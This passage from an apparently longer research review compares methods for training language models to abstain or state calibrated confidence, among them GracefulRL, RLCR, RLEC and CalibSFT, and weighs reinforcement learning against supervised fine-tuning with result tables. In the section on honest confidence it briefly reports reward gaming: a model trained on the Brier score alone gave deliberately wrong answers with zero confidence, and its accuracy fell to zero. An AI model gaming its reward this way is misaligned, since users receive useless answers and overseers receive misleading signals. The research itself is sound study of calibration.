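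To apply this, the algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem (32 in the mathematics experiments) and counts the successes and abstentions. It divides a credit of 1 − c equally among the successes, and a credit of c equally among the successes and abstentions together. Errors receive no credit. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average credit from each attempt's credit and uses the difference to update the model. It also adds a small constant to each count before dividing, so that a single rare success doesn't change the model too much.

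Consider a group with 1 correct answer, 20 abstentions and 11 wrong answers, with c at 0.4 and the constant at 1, as in the language-model experiments:

| Attempt | Reward minus average | GracefulRL credit minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.719 | +0.297 |
| Abstains | +0.119 | −0.003 |
| Wrong | −0.281 | −0.021 |

The ordinary reward makes each of the 20 abstentions more likely, and their combined effect outweighs that of the one success. GracefulRL applies nearly all the reinforcement to the success. On the mathematics problems where RLOO had collapsed, the 1.7B model trained with GracefulRL answered 21% correctly and abstained on 58%. About half of the answers it gave were right, above the threshold of 0.4.

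This protection has a cost, because the new objective no longer follows the threshold exactly. By this report's own calculation, suppose a model solves a task with a probability q that is below c, and can't tell its good attempts at that task from its bad ones. If it attempts the task with probability a, its chance of success is aq and its chance of error is a(1 − q). Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to a to zero gives

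(1 − c)/a = c(1 − q)/(1 − a(1 − q)), and so a = (1 − c)/(1 − q).

With c at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the best policy attempts the task with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A model that maximised expected reward would never attempt it, since 0.1 is below 0.8. The formula also implies that when q is below c, the chance of error is always 1 − c, or 20% here, however small q is. So even a perfectly trained model would keep making some hopeless attempts. These attempts are useful during training, when the model may still improve, but undesirable once people rely on its answers.

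The formula holds only for the exact objective. In a small group, successes at a hard task may be too rare to keep the model trying. With the same c and q but without the added constant, a similar calculation gives a minimum of more than 37 attempts per group, so with 32 the model would stop attempting the task. Arora and colleagues saw a comparable effect in SafeMaze. At c = 0.8, GracefulRL itself collapsed with groups of 16 or 32 but kept some successes with groups of 64. Their proof that the gradient doesn't vanish also applies to the exact objective, not to estimates from a limited number of attempts.

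### Results on competition mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five values of c, from 0 to 0.8. They added an instruction to each problem to match its value of c. The instruction for c = 0 was to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and the one for c = 0.8 was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". Changing the instruction could therefore make a single trained model more or less cautious.

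The model was tested on problems from the 2024 to 2026 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. Changing the instruction from the most optimistic to the most cautious cut the share of wrong responses from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct responses fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Random abstention would have reduced correct and wrong answers by the same proportion. Assuming the model never abstained under the optimistic instruction, about 20.9% of its responses were correct under that instruction and 17.8% under the cautious one. Correct answers fell by about 15% and wrong ones by 89%, so the model clearly abstained selectively. By the same assumption, about two-thirds of the answers it gave under the cautious instruction were correct, which is much better than one in five but short of the 80% that a threshold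 of 0.8 requires.

The model still improved at mathematics as it learned to abstain. Its success rate on AIME generally rose during training at all five levels of caution. The method also worked in Minesweeper, where the model must repeatedly decide whether another move is worth the risk.

The model often wrote about its doubts before it abstained. In one problem, it had to count the ways to divide a 10 × 10 grid into five rectangular loops of cells. It calculated that each loop must contain 20 cells, then found the remaining counting too complex and replied that it didn't know. But the loops can differ in size, since five nested squares with 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 cells also fill the grid. The model was right to abstain, but it didn't mention the mistake that had already made its solution wrong. Its explanation is therefore weak evidence about how it reached the decision.

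### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also report how confident it is and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence (the Brier score).

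Under the Brier score, a model gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is p and the model states confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.40 at 1.

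The reward must also favor correct answers, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving obviously wrong answers with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it did this, and its accuracy fell to zero. Under the combined reward, a model that states its true probability p of being right receives an average of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model always gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

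Other honest scoring rules can lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. In a small prediction game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty stopped making real predictions, while one trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this failure.

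Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model had incomplete information. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

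| Training | HotpotQA: correct | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other sets: correct | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

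Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Their results support this on the question sets other than HotpotQA, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of the answers were right, which doesn't mean the model became better at judging them. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the error on both kinds of test equalled the share of wrong answers, which happens when a model states almost complete confidence in everything. The harm on the other sets also varied by model, and for Qwen3-8B the error rose only from 0.28 to 0.29.

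On HotpotQA, RLCR matched the accuracy of ordinary training to within a percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On the other datasets, its error was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from the instruction to discuss uncertainty. Giving that instruction to the model with the right-or-wrong reward reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the instruction, the RLCR model had an error of 0.09.

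### Does abstention training teach less?

Damani and colleagues argue that a reward for abstaining is less informative than RLCR. Their abstention reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, so the model only had to learn whether its chance of success was above one half, not whether it was 60% or 90%. They add that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop exploring them and lose the chance to improve.

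Their comparison puts abstention training at a disadvantage, however. Because the trained model abstained instead of stating its confidence, the researchers told it never to abstain and then measured its confidence, which it had not practised stating. Its discrimination of 0.61 still suggests it had learned something about which answers were right. RLCR's finer confidence estimates matter mainly when users have different thresholds or change them later.

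Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches by their decisions to answer or abstain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR on the same mathematics problems as GracefulRL. For RLCR, they counted any answer with confidence below a cut-off as an abstention, and varied the cut-off. Averaged over four sets of mathematics and science problems, GracefulRL gave more correct answers than RLCR at every error rate compared, for both models.

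RLCR may not have been at its best in this comparison. The 1.7B model stated only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so a cut-off could sort its answers only coarsely. The 4B model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell while its Brier score kept improving. The researchers tested the version from step 800, which they had chosen by its combined reward on a separate set of problems. Part of GracefulRL's advantage may therefore come from better training in mathematics rather than better self-assessment. Arora and colleagues themselves suggest that a different algorithm might preserve more of RLCR's accuracy.

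### Setting the threshold in the prompt

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, train a model to answer only if its confidence meets whatever threshold the user states in the prompt, such as 0.9. The penalty for a wrong answer rises with the threshold, following the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

Wu and colleagues (2025) had already tried this with GRPO, but their model behaved almost identically whatever the target. According to He and colleagues, the failure comes from the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two abstentions and six wrong answers. Abstaining earns 0 under either target, while a wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. The division removes this difference in penalty,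 which is the only difference between the two targets, so the advantages are the same for both, +1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer.

This happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. Groups with all three kinds, which preserve some of the difference, were rare in Wu and colleagues' method and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

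RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), the method developed by He and colleagues, subtracts the group's average but skips the division. In the example, an abstention then has an advantage of 0.75 at the lower target and 6.75 at the higher one. Without the division, however, a few groups with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. RLEC therefore gradually reduces all the rewards for high targets during training. For a target of 0.9, they begin at 1, 0 and −9 and end at 0.1, 0 and −0.9. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. When the researchers used the reduced rewards from the beginning, the model failed to distinguish the targets.

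Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions with random accuracy targets between 0 and 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested at the highest setting. On AIME, the model responded even to small changes in the target, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of correct ones.

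The comparison with RLCR was mixed. He and colleagues again used a cut-off to turn RLCR's confidence into decisions, and scored both methods by how far they fell short of each target and by an overall measure that also rewards useful answers. When all the questions were pooled, the 4B model trained with RLEC came closer to its targets, with an average shortfall of 0.013 against 0.090 for RLCR, but scored lower on the overall measure, 0.214 against 0.235. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a larger model, RLEC did better on both. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

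The two methods are also closely related. He and colleagues show that RLCR's reward equals twice the score for answering or abstaining, averaged over every threshold between 0 and 1. Training a model to state its confidence honestly thus amounts to training it for all thresholds at once, whereas a fixed reward for abstaining trains it for one. This supports Damani and colleagues' view that a single threshold teaches less, but RLEC shows that abstention training can use more than one.

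RLEC worked least well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the 4B model was right only about 5% of the time when it had to answer. Its average shortfall was 0.381, almost the same as the 0.389 of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The maximum possible was 0.45. It abstained more often than that model, but nearly all the answers it gave were wrong.

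## Whether reinforcement learning teaches limits better than supervised fine-tuning

A suitable reward can teach a model to abstain selectively, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Developers could let a model attempt each task several times, label the task by the results, and use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model those labels. SFT takes less compute per step because the model doesn't have to generate new attempts throughout training. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra compute only if it teaches the model its limits more accurately or does less damage to its other abilities.

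The expectation that reinforcement learning (RL) teaches limits better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) draws on a broader claim in the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which compared the two methods on synthetic tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SFT data in that comparison contained no long written reasoning. Later studies that favoured RL often trained only briefly, used solutions of uneven quality or started from weak models.

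To see whether such conditions matter, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on several other tests and got worse on some. With further passes, many of these scores recovered, then rose above where they started. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming problems. Training on long solutions to Countdown puzzles also raised the science score, to 53%. Training on poorer mathematics solutions lowered the programming score to 20%. Smaller models gained less from good data.

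These experiments varied only SFT, so they don't show that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning. They also measured how well a model solves problems, not how well it recognises the ones it can't solve. But they are evidence against the idea that SFT can only memorise, and they show that a short SFT run or poor training data can make the method look worse than it is.

### The same labels, taught in four ways

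Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two training methods for self-assessment, based on whether models chose to solve a question or delegate it. They used four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion. They trained separate versions on 2,260 mathematics problems, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, and on 3,266 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, health and physics. They tested the models on another 490 mathematics problems and 700 multiple-choice questions.

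All versions of a model were trained on the same five-attempt labels. The simplest kind of SFT trained the model to output the label alone. In the second, the original model was given the label and wrote a rationale for it, and SFT trained the model to produce that rationale followed by the label. The third was the same except that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote the rationale. Under reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own rationale without being given the label.

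The untrained Qwen3 models chose to solve almost every problem, so most groups of 16 decisions received identical rewards and gave reinforcement learning no signal. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up on questions where the 16 decisions were mixed. Only 183 of the 2,260 mathematics problems qualified for the 4B model. Without the warm-up, the 8B model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems, and its macro F1 was 0.49 instead of 0.77. The OLMo2 models didn't need the warm-up because their decisions varied from the start.

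The researchers scored each trained model's decisions against its current ability. They also calculated how much of its original accuracy the model had kept when solving the questions. The table shows the published scores averaged over the six models.

| Training | Mathematics: macro F1 | Accuracy kept | Science: macro F1 | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
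| SFT on labels alone | 0.48 | 34% | 0.39 | 20% |
| SFT with the model's own rationales | 0.71 | 88% | 0.61 | 88% |
| SFT with a larger model's rationales | 0.71 | 91% | 0.62 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Reinforcement learning had the best average on every measure, but its lead in macro F1 was large only in mathematics. In science it led SFT with rationales by only 0.02 or 0.03. The difference there was clearer in accuracy, which SFT reduced by between an eighth and a sixth.

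Accuracy probably collapsed under label-only SFT because the models stopped giving usable answers, not because they forgot their science. OLMo2-7B kept only 0.6% of its accuracy, which puts it far below blind guessing. Perhaps it learned to respond to any question with a label. This also lowers its macro F1, because if a model can no longer answer anything, every question it chooses to solve counts as a mistake, even if the choice would have been sensible before training. The label-only results therefore show a problem with a crude form of SFT, but are weak evidence about how well SFT can teach self-assessment.

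### Where supervised fine-tuning keeps up

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For each model, the next table compares reinforcement learning with the kind of SFT that had the highest macro F1.

| Model | Mathematics: best SFT | Reinforcement learning | Science: best SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
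| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

For the two largest Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning was barely ahead of SFT in mathematics. In science, it tied with SFT at 8B and fell behind at 14B. The comparison somewhat favors SFT because it uses the best of three kinds of SFT, chosen after seeing the results. But if the pattern continued up to the size of leading commercial models, reinforcement learning would have no advantage in deciding which questions to attempt. However, reinforcement learning's lead in mathematics was wider for the larger OLMo2 model, and six models with conflicting results are too few to establish a trend.

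Reinforcement learning still preserved accuracy better. In mathematics, label-only SFT was the best kind of SFT for the 8B and 14B models, but they lost 11% and 16% of their accuracy. In science, the 14B model kept 93% of its accuracy after SFT with its own rationales and all of it after reinforcement learning. Of these two 14B models, the SFT one made slightly better decisions but gave fewer correct answers.

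Self-consistency, a simple method that needs no training, did better in science than either kind of training. It samples several answers to a question and treats their agreement as a measure of confidence. With five answers per question and a cut-off tuned on other questions, it gave Qwen3-4B a macro F1 of 0.75 in science, against 0.64 after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, reinforcement learning did better, with 0.80 against 0.78. Self-consistency takes much more computation, because the model must generate five answers before deciding whether to give one, but the science result shows that trained self-assessment still had a lot of room to improve.

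### Giving supervised fine-tuning a fairer chance

In the main experiment, SFT used a learning rate ten times that of reinforcement learning. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, so the damage from SFT might have come from this setting. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on the 1.7B and 4B models, with three runs of each method and supervised baselines designed to protect the models' ability:

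- SFT with the better of two learning rates, one of them the rate used for reinforcement learning.
- LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.
- SFT with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original output probabilities.
- Mixed SFT, in which half the examples were decisions and half were the model's own correct solutions.
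- SFT that began with the same warm-up questions as reinforcement learning.
- A probe, which is a separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations for a question and leaves the model unchanged.

All the SFT versions learned from the larger model's rationales. Each cell below gives macro F1, followed by the share of accuracy kept.

| Method | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Science, 1.7B | Science, 4B |
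|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, better learning rate | 0.64 (72%) | 0.67 (97%) | 0.58 (85%) | 0.60 (89%) |
| LoRA | 0.73 (99%) | 0.62 (100%) | 0.51 (100%) | 0.54 (100%) |
| KL penalty | 0.63 (91%) | 0.66 (98%) | 0.60 (92%) | 0.59 (90%) |
| Mixed SFT | 0.63 (95%) | 0.75 (100%) | 0.55 (82%) | 0.61 (96%) |
| Same warm-up | 0.69 (72%) | 0.71 (97%) | 0.59 (82%) | 0.65 (89%) |
| Probe | 0.70 (100%) | 0.71 (100%) | 0.55 (100%) | 0.56 (100%) |
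| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 (100%) | 0.85 (103%) | 0.66 (101%) | 0.67 (102%) |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85, while no supervised method scored above 0.75. Several of the supervised methods preserved the model's ability almost perfectly, so the lead can't be due only to the damage ordinary SFT does to that ability. The results were closer in science, where the 4B model scored 0.67 with reinforcement learning and 0.65 with SFT using the same warm-up. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs of the supervised method.

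The scores also depend on the setup. In mathematics, reinforcement learning scored 0.80 for both models in the main experiment, but four or five hundredths higher in the second comparison. Differences of one or two hundredths in the main results, such as those for the 8B and 14B models in mathematics, are therefore too small to favour either method. Nobody has tested whether better SFT would overtake reinforcement learning on the larger models, which were not compared with fairer baselines.

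The supervised versions may also not have trained for long enough. The models in the second comparison received 31 updates in mathematics and 47 in science. Ren and colleagues gave their models 640 updates, and found that SFT on long solutions looked poor early and good later. The rationales here were short explanations of a decision, so training on them may not follow the same pattern, but training the versions that preserve ability for longer would be a reasonable test.

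### The case for a supervised stage

A model that always reports high confidence has difficulty learning from rewards to report low confidence, just as a model that never abstains can't learn from rewards alone to abstain. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this problem limits RLCR, the method that rewards honest confidence, and that SFT can fix the problem.

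Before any further training, three open models, including Qwen3-8B, gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and their wrong answers came with high confidence too. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, but the model still used only a handful of confidence values.

Their explanation resembles the earlier account of why a model that always abstains stops learning: training pushes the model only weakly towards a confidence value it rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0.3 in the other. Stating 0.3 scores about 0.42 better under the Brier score, but the push towards it is only 0.001 × 0.42, or about 0.0004. If the model stated 0.3 one time in ten, the push would be about 0.04, roughly 90 times as strong.

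Overconfidence was worst on tests that were hard or unlike the training problems. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B answered 91% of MATH-500 problems correctly but only 52% of problems in MinervaMath, a harder set. Its average confidence fell by only 10 percentage points. It was overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath, by 29 points on LiveBenchReasoning, a set of reasoning problems, and by 52 points on NQOpen, a set of factual questions, where it was right 23% of the time and reported an average confidence of about 76%.

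Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. The model first answers each training question 50 times. CalibSFT then replaces the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response, which counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate while still separating correct responses from wrong ones.

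Of the original targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. The researchers therefore selected the same number of examples for each target value. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses, but to state the target confidence in all responses, so that it could learn to express doubt about wrong answers without learning the reasoning that led to them.

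The next table shows calibration error on some of the 16 tests, with RLCR starting either from the original model or from the CalibSFT version.

| Test | Correct after RLCR | Error, RLCR alone | Error, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| OlympiadBench | 63% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| LiveBenchReasoning | 32% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| NQOpen | 23% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
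| PopQA | 21% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| WebQuestions | 25% | 0.56 | 0.36 |

CalibSFT removed much of the overconfidence, but the model was still badly miscalibrated on factual questions, with an error of 0.31 to 0.36. Starting from CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination on mathematics and on other subjects for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, not only RLCR.

Training with CalibSFT before RLCR also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to answer. The researchers looked for a confidence cut-off that would keep the error rate among answered mathematics problems below 10%, with a statistical guarantee. Under this limit, the model could answer 31% of the problems with RLCR alone and 63% with CalibSFT first. A perfect ranking of its answers would have allowed 82%.

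### A first stage or a replacement?

Wang and colleagues present CalibSFT as preparation for reinforcement learning, although these results might suggest that SFT should replace it. Their average results for Qwen3-8B show why. They trained the model on mathematics, and the tests outside mathematics covered general reasoning and factual questions.

| Training | Mathematics: correct | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other tests: correct | Calibration error | Discrimination |
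|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone matched RLCR's calibration in mathematics and beat it on the other tests. On those other tests, however, it left the model's discrimination, its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, worse than before training. The model had learned to be less confident in general, but not which unfamiliar questions warranted less confidence. RLCR improved discrimination on both kinds of test, and combining the two methods did best. Discrimination matters more than average confidence for deciding which answers to trust.

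In the same table, the model's discrimination on the mathematics tests rose from 0.72 before RLCR training to 0.82 after it. This weakens Wang and colleagues' criticism of reinforcement learning. They report that discrimination fell during RLCR training, and conclude that the model was only shifting its confidence between a few common values. The results may differ because the training algorithm discarded questions that the model always solved or always failed, leaving those where right and wrong answers are hardest to separate. The model did learn something about its own success, although RLCR's narrow range of confidence values limited what it learned.

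CalibSFT, the supervised stage, also used more compute than RLCR once data collection is counted. The fine-tuning took 8.8 GPU-hours, 6.9% of the 127 that RLCR needed, but generating 50 answers to every training question took about 147 more. Developers can reuse those answers for several reinforcement learning runs. Collecting ten answers per question instead took about 32 GPU-hours and gave nearly the same results after SFT. With ten answers, the whole stage would take about a third as much compute as RLCR.

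Abstain-R1, a model trained to abstain, also went through SFT before reinforcement learning. The warm-up in Yang and colleagues' experiment and the rewritten attempts in CaRL serve a similar purpose within reinforcement learning by ensuring that training rewards or penalises more than one kind of behaviour. A model that already varies its decisions, as the OLMo2 models did, may not need this preparation.

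### What could explain the difference

If reinforcement learning does teach self-assessment better, at least in small models on mathematics, knowing why would let developers tell whether they need reinforcement learning itself or only one part of it, which they might be able to add to supervised fine-tuning.

One possible reason for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it changes the model less. It used a lower learning rate and a KL penalty, which both keep a model close to its starting point. It also reinforces outputs the model already produces, while SFT may force the model to imitate text it would rarely write. Yang and colleagues cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which discusses why reinforcement learning on fresh outputs causes less forgetting. Their own baselines suggest that small changes help explain why models keep their ability, but not why they assess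 themselves better. LoRA preserved nearly all of the models' accuracy in every setting, yet its macro F1 was well below reinforcement learning's.

The content of the training examples also affects how much accuracy a model keeps. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on its confidence statements, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 59% to 44%. When they also trained it on its own correct solutions, accuracy stayed at 59%. Label-only SFT in Yang and colleagues' study also left out solutions, and it lowered accuracy far more. But including solutions does not always prevent a loss. Yang and colleagues' mixed SFT included the model's own solutions, and the 1.7B model still lost 18% of its accuracy in science.

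Training a model on its own writing doesn't seem to be enough. SFT with the model's own rationales was no better on average than SFT with a larger model's rationales. However, the model wrote these rationales after being told the label. Someone told that a problem is too hard can find something difficult about it, and a model that imitates such explanations learns to justify a decision but not to reach one. Under reinforcement learning, the model had to reach the decision itself, and training strengthened the rationales that led to correct decisions.

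A natural test would be to have the model write rationales without seeing the label, then use only those that end in the correct decision for SFT. None of the supervised baselines did this. If this training closed the gap with reinforcement learning, the advantage would come from the kind of rationale. If a gap remained, the reason might be that reinforcement learning keeps generating new rationales as the model changes, or that it also learns from wrong decisions.

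Reasoning before deciding could also matter. To test this, Yang and colleagues took models trained to write a rationale first and asked them to give the decision first. In mathematics, the 1.7B model's macro F1 stayed at 0.80. In science, the scores of the 1.7B and 4B models fell by 0.04 or 0.05. The rationale therefore contributed little to the decision at test time in mathematics, where reinforcement learning had its largest lead. Writing rationales might still have helped the models during training, which this experiment can't show. In SFT, rationales greatly helped the smaller models, but in mathematics the 8B and 14B models made better decisions after training on labels alone.

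The number of updates is easier to rule out as the reason that SFT did more damage. In the main experiment, the published batch sizes imply that most of the models in mathematics received about 280 updates under SFT and about 565 smaller ones under reinforcement learning, not counting the warm-up. The second comparison used the same batch size for both methods but didn't match the amount of computation. Reinforcement learning generated and scored 16 decisions for each question, while SFT had one target to imitate, so reinforcement learning may have extracted more information from each question.

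Yang and colleagues fixed the labels before training, so their experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning can track changes in a model's ability. Their reinforcement-trained models stayed accurate because their ability hardly changed. A reward based on fresh attempts, like those Guan, Arora and Damani and their respective colleagues used, would track such changes. Guan and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing CaRL with RFT, which uses a fixed set of examples. Their most informative results come from puzzles harder than those used in training.

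## Whether the learned limit carries over to harder tasks

In everyday use, a model will be given tasks harder than any it was trained on. If it has learned the limit of its own ability, it should abstain more often as tasks get harder, even when they are harder than its training tasks. If it has only learned how often to abstain on each kind of training task, its behaviour on other tasks is hard to predict. Researchers can distinguish these two cases by training a model on easier tasks and testing it on harder ones, which they call extrapolation.

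Guan and colleagues draw a conclusion about extrapolation from their Countdown results, but their hardest test puzzles had no more numbers than their hardest training puzzles. Three other studies come closer to testing extrapolation. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on easy questions about facts that change over time and tested it on hard ones. Yang and colleagues gave olympiad problems to a model that had learned to solve mathematics problems or delegate them. Arora and colleagues trained a model on short games of Minesweeper and tested it on longer ones.

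| Test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Harder than training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Puzzles with 4, 6 and 8 numbers | New puzzles with 4, 6 and 8 numbers | No |
| Changing facts | Easy questions only, or Hard only | Easy and Hard questions | Yes, from Easy to Hard |
| Olympiad mathematics | School arithmetic up to AIME | Olympiad problems in rated bands | Probably, in the top bands |
| Minesweeper | Boards that take 6 to 8 turns | Boards that take 6 to 12 turns | Partly |

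### Countdown, level by level

The table shows the futile rate (wrong answers as a share of all failures) at each level for three versions of Qwen3-8B from Guan and colleagues' experiment. One was trained with a three-outcome reward alone, one with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and one with CaRL, which adds rewritten failures as examples of abstention.

| Training | 4 numbers | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
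|---|---|---|---|
| Three-outcome reward alone | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| RFT | 2.8% | 14.4% | 20.4% |
| CaRL | 2.0% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

Guan and colleagues point out that RFT's futile rate rises sevenfold from the easiest level to the hardest. They conclude that supervised learning fails to extrapolate to harder tasks, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model learn the limits of its ability across levels.

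Neither method had to extrapolate, because all three levels were in the training set. RFT's 20.4% means that it learned one of those levels less well than CaRL did. We can't infer from this how either model would handle ten numbers.

The sevenfold rise is also weaker evidence than it seems, because CaRL's own rate rises about fourfold and both rates start very small. At four numbers, the rates are 2.82% for RFT and 1.96% for CaRL, which match two wrong answers among 71 failures and one among 51. Larger counts could give the same percentages, but the models presumably solve most four-number puzzles, which leaves few failures to count. If CaRL's figure does come from one wrong answer among 51 failures, a second wrong answer would have reduced its rise from fourfold to twofold.

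From six numbers to eight, CaRL's rate grew by 45% and RFT's by 41%. The gap widened from 8.8 to 12.3 percentage points, but RFT's rate stayed at about two and a half times CaRL's.

The comparison also does not cleanly separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of supervised learning. The version with the three-outcome reward alone, the purest case of reinforcement learning in the table, gave a wrong answer in more than 95% of its failures at every level. RFT did far better. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the futile rate over all levels was 23% for the reward alone, 15% for RFT and 1% for CaRL. CaRL's advantage therefore seems to depend on the abstentions that the researchers wrote into its training data, and a supervised method could also learn from such examples.

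CaRL probably also had more of these examples for eight-number puzzles, where they mattered most, because it turns every failed attempt into an abstention and attempts at those puzzles fail most often. RFT could use only the abstentions already among the collected outputs, and Guan and colleagues don't report how many came from each level. Few may have come from the hardest level, since even the untrained Qwen3-32B abstained on only about 30% of the hardest puzzles it couldn't reliably solve. In that case, RFT would do worst on eight-number puzzles simply because it had too few examples.

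RFT also used a learning rate 80 times higher. The two methods calculate their updates differently, so they needn't use the same rate. But Guan and colleagues report only one setting for RFT, and a lower rate might have given a different result.

CaRL kept its futile rate below 10% on the hardest puzzles, apparently without giving up immediately. It worked longer on harder puzzles, averaging 1,804 tokens per response at four numbers and 6,156 at eight. RFT averaged 9,133 tokens at eight numbers, with worse results. A model that searches, checks its attempts and then gives up might well behave sensibly with nine or ten numbers. Training on four and six numbers and testing on eight would directly test whether this behavior carries over to harder puzzles, and the experiment would be easy to arrange because a program generates the puzzles.

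### Easy and hard questions about changing facts

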